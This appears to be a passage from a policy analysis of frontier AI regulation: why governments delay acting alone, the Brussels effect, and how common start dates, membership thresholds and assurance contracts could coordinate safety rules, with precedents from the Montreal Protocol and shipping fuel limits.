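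In Britain the reasons are more mixed. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but the country still has no frontier AI law. Abiri attributes the delay to a fear that overly prescriptive rules would scare off investment. This is a fear of acting alone, because investors can go elsewhere only if other countries have lighter rules. The Guardian article he cites, from June 2025, also reported that ministers were planning a more comprehensive bill, which would be a reason for delay whatever other countries did.

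#### The European postponement

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of these were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A month before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys.

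In the preamble, EU lawmakers explained the delay by saying that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. They wrote that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs, meaning compliance costs. The preamble doesn't mention rivals abroad. An article on eTrade for all, a UN-led platform for digital trade, likewise took the 16-month delay as a sign that the EU's regulatory ambition had exceeded its capacity.

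But official reasons aren't always the only ones. A document on IPEX, a website where the EU's parliaments share papers, describes the amendment as part of a program to make Europe more competitive and reduce the regulatory burden. The Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025), a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes heavy lobbying by industry and member states, and notes that the slowdown came months after the United States and China announced ambitious plans for AI.

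The EU's choice of which duties to postpone is better evidence than either account. If lawmakers had mainly feared falling behind in the AI race, they would have had most reason to relax the duties on general-purpose models, which frontier developers build. *The Washington Effect*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA while Brussels was debating a pause, described a delay of 12 to 24 months to those duties as likely too. They took effect on time, in August 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not suspend them, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains. The amendment also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. So unready standards probably explain most of the postponement, and concern about competitiveness probably gave lawmakers a reason to allow more time.

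### Where governments moved first

The table sets out four rules that governments adopted without any promise from other countries to do the same.

| Rule | Main duties | In effect from |
|---|---|---|
| China's measures on generative AI services | Security assessments, registration of algorithms and limits on content | 15 August 2023 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation; for the riskiest models, evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports | 2 August 2025, or 2027 for models already on sale by then |
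| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general safety law for frontier AI. It requires providers of models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable models, to assess and reduce the dangers those models create and to report serious incidents and their responses to them, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, but the code does not replace the law, as *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) notes.

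The EU could impose these duties at little risk to its own industry, because the companies they affect most are American. Mistral, the best-known European developer, has "fallen far behind", according to the researcher Jonas Geiping, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The EU is therefore a weak test of whether a government will burden its own frontier developers when other governments don't burden theirs.

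California is a better test, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Its governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, when there was no federal AI law. The law mostly requires large developers to publish and report information. It doesn't require outside approval before a release or limit the pace of research.

New York then moved toward California's approach. Its amended RAISE Act drops the audits in the original bill and closely follows SB 53, down to the same revenue threshold. A developer that already complies in California will have little more to do in New York. Illinois has followed with SB 315. But copying can also weaken a law, because a state that wants to match another state's law has to drop whatever that law doesn't require.

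China acted first. Its rules took effect two years before Europe's duties for general-purpose models, and required services to pass security checks and uphold "core socialist values". The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Abiri, called the measures "quite heavy-handed", and analysts in China warned that they might slow domestic companies more than Western ones.

Competition still seems to have influenced the details. The government dropped two parts of its draft, a licensing requirement for all services and a demand that AI output be truthful. Reuters called the final version "far less onerous" and reported that Beijing wanted to support the technology. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage. The rules could be strict on paper and lenient in practice if officials approve most applicants. By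 March 2025, 346 services had registered. Chinese officials deliberate in private, though, so outsiders must infer their motives from public statements and successive drafts.

The measures also apply only to services offered to the public, so a company can train a more powerful model, or use one for its own research, without going through the same process. The Communist Party wants to control what chatbots tell Chinese citizens whether or not America regulates its own. In the earlier model, the Party's benefit *b* from this rule is high even if nobody else adopts it.

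### The Brussels effect

Governments may not need to wait for one another. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that the regulators of a large market can set rules for the rest of the world, because companies find it easier to follow that market's strictest rules everywhere than to make a separate product for each country. She calls this the Brussels effect, after the seat of the EU's main institutions. If it works for AI, a single government can create something close to a common rule without anyone else's agreement.

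Bradford's conditions, as summarized by Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, are:

- A large market, which companies would be sorry to lose.
- Regulatory capacity: enough expertise to write good rules and enforce them.
- Strict rules, since companies already meet standards that are no tougher than those elsewhere.
- Inelastic demand: customers can't easily escape the rules by buying elsewhere or doing without.
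- Indivisibility: companies would find it expensive to make one version for the regulated market and another for everyone else.

The effect is *de facto* when companies change what they sell in other countries, and *de jure* when other governments copy the law. The EU's data protection law of 2018 had both effects. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study in which 58% of popular websites gave American users the rights to erase their data and to take it elsewhere, which the law had created for Europeans. Six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had already adopted similar rules.

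#### Two decisions for a company

In Siegmann and Anderljung's account, a company first decides whether to stay in the European market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a second version for other countries. As a simplification, suppose selling the compliant version outside Europe would cost the company *L* a year in lost customers and extra expenses, and maintaining a second version would cost *M* a year. The company sells the compliant version everywhere if *M* is greater than *L*.

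For example, suppose (with invented figures) that Europe requires a filter that would lose a chatbot company $30 million a year in other countries. If the company can switch the filter off outside Europe for $5 million, it will do so. But if Europe requires the company to remove dangerous material from a model's training data, a separate version for other countries might need a second training run costing $100 million. The company would do better to sell the European version everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung call a change made so early in development "early forking", and they expect that rules requiring such changes will spread furthest.

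They also expect the effect to be stronger when a few multinational companies dominate an industry, because those companies can all adopt the European standard worldwide without putting any of them at a disadvantage. The EU's chemical rules spread around the world because the chemical trade is global, while its rules on metals did not, because metal companies mostly sell within one region. Frontier AI resembles chemicals in this respect.

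#### Do frontier models fit?

Two years before the AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung thought a *de facto* effect was likely for some general-purpose models if the final law covered them and compliance required early changes. The final law does cover them. Siegmann and Anderljung also estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market, so companies would lose a lot of revenue by leaving it.

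The second condition holds only in part. A developer needs to evaluate a model's dangers only once, and if it reduces them by changing the model itself, customers everywhere benefit. But it can also reduce them with filters and account checks, which can differ by country. Published safety frameworks are even more widely available, since anyone can read them online. The effect of one government's rules abroad is hard to measure, though, because a developer that publishes a single framework for everybody may be doing so to comply with EU law, to comply with California law, or because it had already promised to.

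Developers of frontier models can also release a model elsewhere first and bring it to Europe later, or leave out some of its features, an option that doesn't fit neatly into either of the two decisions. A study by GovAI, a research center in Britain, looked at 375 large language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal, gives the study's main figures. At least 11% of releases by companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for Britain. Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached European users of its web app 71 days late.

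Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases of delay or non-release that the researchers found. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reported that the chief obstacle was data protection law. The AI Act is too recent to explain many of these cases. Britain kept a very similar data protection law when it left the EU but had fewer delays. The researchers attribute the difference to the EU's tougher enforcement and its slowness in explaining how the law applies to language models. If they are right, a government that goes first can avoid some delays by giving companies clear guidance early.

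These figures partly support Bradford, since nearly nine in ten releases reached Europe without a recorded delay. But a late release weakens the effect even when the company eventually complies. If the company does the extra safety work only for the European launch, people elsewhere have already used the model for weeks without that protection. Europeans also lose out when their government goes first, because they get the model later.

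#### When another government controls the supply

The Brussels effect also depends on companies being free to decide where they sell. When US export controls made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Europe lost access too, for reasons unrelated to its own rules. The European Commission could only object that such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reported.

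Europe still has some influence. American developers count on European customers to help pay for training and data centers, according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested that Europe secure its access through contracts tied to data center investment, backed by credible trade threats. This approach would be much more confrontational than setting a product standard and letting it spread through the market.

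#### Have other governments copied Europe?

Few governments have adopted AI rules like Europe's on their own. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had two AI laws that followed the European model and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought that California might follow Europe, as it had on data protection. California did pass an AI law, SB 53, but it is a narrow law about frontier developers and has nothing like the long list of high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act.

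Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, suggests that the AI Act can also be seen as one of several approaches whose makers can learn from one another. This view seems closer to what has happened with frontier models. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU also partly copied the industry's own safety frameworks, which made their rules cheaper to follow but kept them close to what the companies had already accepted.

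### Does deregulation make a country safer?

Abiri rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules now to win the AI race and plans to deal with the dangers afterwards. He disputes the three assumptions mentioned earlier, about lasting leads, slow regulation and the security that comes from winning.

He cites how quickly China caught up as evidence against a lasting lead. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model comparable to one of OpenAI's best for about $6 million, when American competitors were spending roughly $100 million, though its full development costs were probably much higher. Ideas spread when researchers change jobs, companies publish their models, or thieves steal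 them.

Abiri draws his evidence on speed from other industries. After Congress reformed drug approval in 1992, the median review time for a new medicine eventually fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Financial companies that tested products under the supervision of Britain's regulator got them authorized 40% faster than usual. He admits that bad rules can do harm, and cites estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. But in his examples of success, he mostly compares good regulation with clumsy regulation. A drug company would get to market even faster with no review at all, so these examples don't show that a country with rules can keep up with one that has none.

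Abiri's argument about security is stronger. A government that removes AI safeguards exposes its own citizens to cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons made with AI's help, and its adversaries can steal or copy whatever its companies build. Better safeguards on a country's own models would reduce some of those dangers even if its rivals did nothing.

Abiri takes the best reply from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and tries to answer it. A lead in AI may grow by itself once AI systems help to improve their successors, while discoveries about safety spread to everyone. A country that slows down would then lose its position for good, and its rivals would benefit from its safety work without having to do it themselves. Abiri answers that early rules on nuclear, chemical and biological technology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. But his main example is the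 Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds nearly every country, so it is evidence for a common rule and only weak evidence about a country that restrains itself alone.

Abiri's figures on China's progress have a similar weakness, because they come from a period when people still did most AI research. They can't show how long a lead would last if AI did the research instead. The claim that good rules needn't slow developers down can't apply to a limit on the pace of research, because the limit is meant to slow them down. Abiri therefore gives governments good reason to adopt testing, reporting and security rules without waiting for others, but he leaves most of the case against slowing down alone unanswered.

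### Which rules governments adopt alone

So far, governments have largely acted as we would expect from this division. Some of the rules they have adopted alone require developers to publish, assess and report, and others control what the public can see. These rules cost a large company little compared with its revenue, and a developer can comply without delaying its next model. No government has imposed a lasting limit on the pace of frontier research alone. We can't be sure that fear of acting alone is the reason, since some leaders, including Trump, might reject such a limit even if every rival accepted it.

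The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a partial exception, because it cost an American company far more than any reporting rule. But it was meant to prevent foreign access to powerful models. Such a restriction also hurts the country's rivals, so a government has much less reason to wait for them before imposing it.

Compulsory testing by outsiders before a release falls somewhere in between. China already requires a security assessment for public services, but much of it concerns political content. In September 2026, more than twenty national leaders jointly called for mandatory testing of frontier models. Most of their countries have no frontier developer to slow down, but customers there might get new models late, and a developer could easily skip a small country that demanded tests by itself.

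## How a common-date commitment works

Countries that won't act alone to require outside tests could promise to require them together, and developers could make the same kind of promise. Such a promise can include up to three mechanisms, each of which addresses a different fear.

- A common date removes the fear of being early, because nobody bears the costs while rivals are still getting ready.
- An entry-into-force threshold is the number or share of parties that must join before the agreement binds any of them. It makes each signature a conditional commitment, a promise to adopt the measure if enough others do, and removes the fear of being alone.
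- Reciprocal enforcement means that the other parties respond when one cheats, perhaps by suspending their own compliance or cutting off trade. It reduces the fear of being cheated, as long as they can detect the cheating.

An agreement may have one of these devices and lack the others. If five developers announce that they will all start testing on 1 January and two of them don't, the common date does not protect the other three. A treaty that needs four members to take effect, but lets each choose its own starting day, protects members from being alone but not from starting before the others. Even with both a date and a threshold, a party can sign, start on time and quietly stop a week later.

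### Starting one at a time

In the earlier five-actor example, an actor that adopts alone loses 6 from exposure, and this loss falls by 1.5 with each rival that follows. If these are losses per quarter and one actor adopts each quarter, the first loses 6, then 4.5, then 3, then 1.5, for a total of 15. Later adopters lose less, and until they adopt, they profit at the expense of those that already have. The table also treats the earlier free-riding gain of up to 2 as a quarterly amount.

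| Order of adoption | Exposure cost, one adopter per quarter | Free-riding gain while waiting | Exposure cost with a common date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A common date saves the five actors a total of 30, although each still pays its compliance cost. It also settles who goes first, which matters because no actor wants to be among the first three to adopt when *b* = 4.5.

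The zeros in the last column apply if all five actors adopt the rules on the common date. If one adopts them a quarter late, each of the other four loses 1.5 and the late adopter gains 2.

### How many must join

A threshold protects signatories if too few actors sign. The next table shows how much an actor gains or loses by signing, compared with not signing, when *b* = 4.5. The values hold if signatories keep their word and nobody adopts the measure until the agreement takes effect.

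| Others who sign | Threshold of two | Threshold of three | Threshold of four | Threshold of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | +3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | −0.5 | +9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | +0.5 | +0.5 | +15.5 | 0 |
| Four | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +21.5 |

With a threshold of four, signing never leaves an actor worse off than not signing. If fewer than three others sign, its signature doesn't bind it to anything. If exactly three others sign, its signature brings the agreement into force, and the actor gets 15.5 instead of 0. If all four others sign, the actor gets 21.5 by signing and 20 by staying out.

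A threshold of two doesn't give this protection. Once two actors have signed, the agreement is in force whether or not a third joins, and the third would get 9.5 by joining but 10 by staying out. The agreement can therefore stall at two members, who get 3.5 each while the three outsiders get 10 each.

Four is the smallest number of members at which each does best to stay even if the others would continue without it. With three members, one would gain 0.5 by leaving if the other two carried on. A threshold of three is therefore less safe than four, although the two look equally safe in the table.

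A higher threshold gives members more protection but makes the agreement less likely to take effect. Suppose each actor has a 90% chance of signing, independently of the rest. At least four will sign 92% of the time, but all five will sign only 59% of the time. A threshold of five also gives each actor a veto, which it can use to demand an exemption or a payment, since the others stand to gain 21.5 each. A threshold of four removes that veto, but each member loses 1.5 a quarter for as long as the fifth actor stays out.

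A threshold can also give an actor a reason to sign when it would rather free ride. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where *b* = 2, an actor whose four rivals have signed under a threshold of five gets 9 if it signs and 0 if it refuses, because no one adopts the rules unless all five sign. But the threshold doesn't prevent cheating, since once the agreement is in force, the actor would get 10 by secretly breaking its promise.

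With a threshold of four and *b* = 2, each of four members would get 5.5, while the fifth actor would get 10 by staying out, so all five would prefer to be the one that stays out. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why countries that want to free ride would bind themselves to a minimum membership. In their model, countries first set the minimum and then decide whether to sign. The result is a treaty with a binding minimum that only some countries join, which they offer as an explanation for the minimum-membership clauses in most environmental treaties.

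Real parties also differ in importance, so counting members may not be enough. Small island states led the way to the 60 ratifications that the UN's High Seas Treaty needed to take effect, while major powers lagged, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Fresh hope for healthy oceans*. An AI agreement could reach 60 members without including any country that has a frontier developer. It could instead take effect only when its members together control, say, 90% of the computing power used to train frontier models. Any country that controlled more than 10% could then block the agreement by staying out.

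### Promises that depend on other people's

In economics, an assurance contract is a promise to contribute only if enough others do. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains it with a town that must build a dike six feet high before a flood. A lower dike would be useless. Each resident gets 900 if everyone helps, but loses 100 if they work on the dike and the others don't finish it. A resident who stays at home while the others build it gets 950. Residents therefore have reason both to wait and to free ride.

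If the mayor promises that work will begin only when enough people have come to the town hall, no one's effort is wasted, but a resident still does better by staying at home while the others work. If the mayor promises to build only when every resident agrees to help, the dike won't be built if even one stays at home, so each resident chooses between 900 and 0.

Tabarrok considers even this arrangement fragile, because one person's mistake would make it fail and doubt alone could do the same. If residents expect somebody to refuse, they won't bother to walk to the town hall, and the arrangement will fail because they stayed away.

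His solution is the dominant assurance contract, which an organizer offers to every resident on the same terms. If too few accept, the organizer pays a bonus to each person who did. If enough accept, each of them pays a fixed price and the organizer builds the dike. When the contract requires everyone's agreement, accepting is the best choice whatever the others do. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of someone who contributes $80 to something worth $100 to them. They gain $20 if the contract succeeds and collect the bonus if it fails.

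The same idea could help with the zeros in the threshold table. Suppose joining an agreement costs 0.2 in legal fees. An actor that expects the agreement to miss its threshold would then rather not sign. If a government or foundation promised to pay each signatory 0.3 in that case, the actor would sign anyway, and its signature would make missing the threshold less likely.

Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that such bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments he ran with two colleagues. But his theory suggests that they become less reliable when the organizer doesn't know how much each person values the project. In one of his examples, with a large group whose valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the most profitable contract succeeds only half the time. The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant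 assurance contracts* argues that these contracts can't raise much money where it is hard to find many people who value the good above some minimum. Organizers of an AI agreement would also have trouble judging valuations, because a developer can easily misstate how much it wants its rivals to slow down.

A safety measure also differs from a dike because a developer has to keep complying for years, whereas Tabarrok's organizer collects a payment under a contract. A bonus for signing does nothing to stop the developer from cheating later.

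### "I will if you will"

*How to design climate negotiations* (MacKay, Cramton and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar proposal. It argues that countries would not solve climate change by each choosing a target and then reviewing one another's progress. It recommends a common commitment instead, preferably to a single global carbon price. Each country would charge polluters enough to match the agreed price, but could decide how to do so. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft explain in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation* that a country then knows it must contribute only if all the others have to follow the same rule.

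A common commitment gives a selfish company a reason to vote for a strict rule. In the first example, each of the five companies does best to pledge no testing when asked only about its own, because a month of testing costs it $10 million and brings it only $4 million. But when asked how much testing all five should have to do, each does best to choose at least a month, because it would then receive $20 million for the $10 million it spends.

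The company would still save money by breaking the rule after the vote. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* makes this point about a different scheme, in which each country promises to cut its emissions further when others cut theirs. Such promises are "cheap talk" if countries are free to go back on them. The paper relies partly on the rule in international law that countries must honor treaties in force, but that rule doesn't specify what to do when a country ignores it.

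### Barrett on minimum membership

The economist Scott Barrett thinks negotiators should design treaties to need as little enforcement as possible. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, he writes that limits on emissions are hard to enforce because of both free riding and a lack of assurance. *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016) distinguishes treaties that urge countries to act in the common interest, treaties that punish free riders, and the few that coordinate what countries do. In a set of slides, Barrett wrote that the international system is "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination."

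A treaty can sometimes turn an enforcement problem into a coordination problem by changing what countries gain from joining. Barrett modelled a treaty whose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out the payoffs. Suppose there are *N* countries and *z* others have joined. Cutting emissions costs a country *L* more than it gains from its own cut, and each lost trading partner costs it *t*. A new member can't trade with the *N* − *z* − 1 countries still outside, while a country that stays out can't trade with the *z* members. Joining pays when

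*t*(2*z* + 1 − *N*) > *L*

With five countries and both costs equal to 1, a country loses 1 by joining two others but gains 1 by joining three. Without the trade ban, it would lose 1 however many others had joined. The ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. A minimum membership of four then gets the countries past the tipping point together, after which the fifth has good reason to join too.

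But the threat to stop trading has to be credible. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A country that imposes them also hurts itself. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) found in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a shared benefit creates a coordination game at best, so countries might still get stuck in the bad equilibrium.

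Fear of a catastrophe can have the same effect as a trade ban if everyone knows where the danger begins. A large country will hold back if it is confident that enough others will too, and that together they can stay below the danger point. But according to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the danger point turns the situation back into a prisoner's dilemma. AI developers don't know how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe, so fear alone is unlikely to sustain an AI agreement.

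### From agreement to review

A commitment that uses all three devices has seven steps, and a party may withdraw at any of them.

1. Agree the measure. The parties decide exactly what each must do, such as four weeks of outside testing before every release. One may walk out because the wording burdens it more than its rivals, or because it would rather nobody adopted the measure.
2. Sign. A party may refuse because it hopes to free ride, or because it doubts that its main rival will sign. Another may sign for the good publicity and intend to leave later.
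3. Reach the threshold. If this takes years, early signatories may lose patience or elect new governments. The last party needed can threaten to stay out unless the others offer it special terms.
4. Prepare. Legislators pass laws and developers hire evaluators, so the costs begin before the measure does. A party that sees its rivals doing nothing will be tempted to stop preparing as well.
5. Confirm readiness. Each party shows the others that it can start on time. If one can't, the rest may pull out to avoid being exposed.
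6. Start together. A party might back out at the last moment, when its rivals have already moved staff and delayed releases.
7. Review. The parties check one another's compliance and decide whether the measure is worth keeping. A party may leave because it has caught a rival cheating, because the costs are higher than it expected, or because an outsider is catching up.

The order matters because a date fixed years in advance may arrive before enough parties have joined. A draft statute in UNCITRAL's *Thresholds for entry into force of the Statute of the Advisory Centre* avoids this by taking effect six months after it has a minimum number of members and they have promised a minimum amount of money. An AI agreement could use the same method and give its members six months for steps 4 and 5.

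The parties also need to decide in advance what happens if one of them isn't ready. If everyone waits for the slowest, any party can delay the agreement indefinitely by failing to prepare. If the others start without it, they are exposed until it catches up. They could make the start conditional on four parties being ready, for the same reason they required four signatures.

A threshold can keep members from leaving as well as encourage them to join. If an agreement in the five-actor example has exactly four members and lapses when one leaves, the departing member's payoff falls from 15.5 to 0. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes a gentler version from the theory of environmental treaties, in which all members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves. Doing less punishes the country that left, but it also hurts the remaining members, who lose some of the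 shared benefit. With AI, this response could mean restarting dangerous research, so rivals may prefer a penalty that hurts only the cheat, such as losing access to advanced chips.

### The Simultaneous Policy campaign

John Bunzl's Simultaneous Policy campaign, or Simpol, asks politicians to sign a pledge to support measures on global problems when "all or sufficient" governments agree to implement them at the same time. Supporters tell candidates that they will strongly favor those who sign.

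Simpol's *Who's already on our side* gives an unusually clear test for which policies need a common date. A policy qualifies if a country, or a small group of countries, would suffer a significant competitive disadvantage by adopting it alone. The campaign leaves other policies to national governments. The test is roughly whether the exposure cost is large. It doesn't cover whether a country would still gain by cheating once the others had adopted the policy, so policies that also need enforcement can pass.

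Simpol's policies would take effect on an agreed date, but only after every participating country had passed the necessary laws. Simpol would also combine several issues into one package, so that a country that lost on one could gain on another. For example, a government that disliked limits on AI research might accept them in return for debt relief.

Support in Britain has grown slowly. Voters elected ten signatories to Parliament in 2005, according to a campaign statement on Indymedia (2005). In *Climate urgency builds parliamentary support for Simultaneous Policy*, Flynn (2007) put the number of signatory MPs at 24, and Simpol now claims more than 100. It also lists members of parliament in Germany, Ireland, Canada and several other countries.

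Signing commits these politicians to very little. Simpol's *Politicians' Pledge Form* states that support is only "in principle", that signatories must agree again in writing before voting for any specific policy, and that they can cancel at any time. More than two decades after the campaign began, Simpol hasn't developed its policies in detail, and it plans to do so only when enough politicians have signed. In terms of the seven steps, it has collected signatures before agreeing the measure. The number of signatories suggests that many politicians like the idea of acting together, but it doesn't show how many would accept a particular sacrifice.

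### AI proposals with conditional triggers

Some proposals for AI are conditional in a different sense. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which governments would regulate every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Government AI safety institutes would evaluate these models during development. If an institute decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member countries would have to make sure its development paused.

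The pause therefore depends on how dangerous the model is, not on how many countries have joined. Scholefield and colleagues say the United States and China must join for the treaty to be effective, but they propose no number of ratifications and no common start date. A country that fears acting alone would still need a membership threshold, perhaps one that requires both of those countries to join, which would give each a veto.

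*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme for developers instead of governments. When evaluations find dangerous capabilities in one developer's model, other developers would pause related work too. This removes much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone. It may also make developers more honest, since a company has less reason to hide a bad result if its rivals must stop too. But a company that is sure its own models are safe may resent stopping because of another company's model.

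Both proposals depend on a trigger that the parties will accept when it goes off, because a company could otherwise dispute the test result instead of pausing. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in wording can greatly affect a model's performance in an evaluation, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has said evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A worrying result doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, because a model that answers questions about biology can't necessarily help a novice build a weapon. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose work they review, suggests tests that would clearly persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

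Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but experts disagree about where to set the limit. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. Any limit also becomes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, so some researchers would revise it every couple of months. Each revision would reopen the first of the seven steps and give the parties another chance to withdraw.

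Another proposal in the review, by Robert Trager and his coauthors, resembles Barrett's trade ban. An international organization would certify countries that meet agreed AI standards. To keep their certificates, countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both joined, other countries would have a strong reason to follow, but the plan gives neither of those two much reason to go first.

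Neither the conditional treaty nor coordinated pausing appears to have become a working agreement. Chatham House notes that political leaders have been moving away from slowdowns and moratoriums. When OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026, no agreement required its rivals to stop too.

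## Common dates in other fields

Governments have used common dates and thresholds for decades in fields where going first is expensive, with mixed results. They kept to the dates for phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals and cleaning up ships' fuel, but have delayed new bank rules by years. A global minimum tax took effect, but American companies were later exempted from part of it. A compact among US states still doesn't have enough members to take effect.

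### The Montreal Protocol

For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. A country that gave them up alone would raise its own manufacturers' costs while foreign competitors kept using them, and the ozone layer would keep thinning anyway. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978 without waiting for an international agreement. By the time countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol, American chemical companies preferred international limits to further rules that bound only them.

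Countries agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Its starting clause, in UNEP's *Article 16*, combined a date with two thresholds. The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 parties had ratified it by then and those parties accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Otherwise it would take effect 90 days after they met both conditions. Unlike the High Seas Treaty, it therefore could not start without the big users of CFCs. Enough governments ratified it in time, and it took effect on the planned day.

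The first limit on CFCs began six months later, on 1 July 1989. From then on, developed countries could consume no more than they had in 1986. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports (British government's copy, FCDO 1990), so a country couldn't comply by replacing its own production with imports.

A later step was to halve both consumption and production. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018 copy), this cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise, so one reluctant government couldn't delay it. The parties eventually went faster than planned. An encyclopedia article, *Montreal Protocol*, gives the revised schedule for developed countries as a 75% cut by 1994 and a complete phase-out by 1996.

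The treaty also made staying out expensive. Article 4 required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, so a country that hoped to profit from its neighbors' restraint would lose them as customers. This rule is a real example of the kind of trade ban Barrett modelled. The threat was easy to believe because members were already giving up CFCs and lost little by refusing to buy them.

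Developing countries had used far fewer CFCs and did not want the treaty to hold back their industries. They got later deadlines: a 50% cut by 2005, an 85% cut by 2007 and a complete phase-out by 2010, measured from their 1995–97 average. The treaty therefore had two common dates for ending CFCs, 14 years apart. Factories in developed countries could meanwhile produce extra CFCs, up to 15% of their 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries. From 1990, richer members paid into a fund that helped developing countries switch away from CFCs.

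The treaty began with 46 signatories and now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations, according to Kiwix's *Montreal Protocol*. But its success doesn't show that a date and a trade ban are enough, because chemical companies also found substitutes for CFCs, which made the phase-out much cheaper than it might have been. Cheating also remained possible long after the last deadline. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising again for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Foreign scientists could detect large releases of CFCs by measuring the air.

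### The shipping sulfur limit

Large ships have traditionally burned heavy fuel oil, which is cheap but emits sulfur oxides that damage the lungs. An owner who switched to cleaner fuel before competitors did would pay more for each voyage than they would on the same route. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, therefore set one date for the whole world. On 1 January 2020, the maximum sulfur content of ships' fuel fell from 3.5% to 0.50%, according to the law firm Thommessen's *IMO 2020 Global Sulphur Cap*. Ships with scrubbers, which clean the exhaust, could keep using the cheaper fuel.

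The date could have slipped, because the rule called for a review, due by 2018, of whether refineries could supply enough cleaner fuel. The IMO completed the review two years early and found that supplies would be sufficient, according to the *Guidelines for consistent implementation* from AMSA, Australia's maritime regulator. Governments then decided in 2016 to keep the date, as the legal scholars Lewins and Loxham recount. This gave refiners and shipowners more than three years to prepare for a date they could take seriously.

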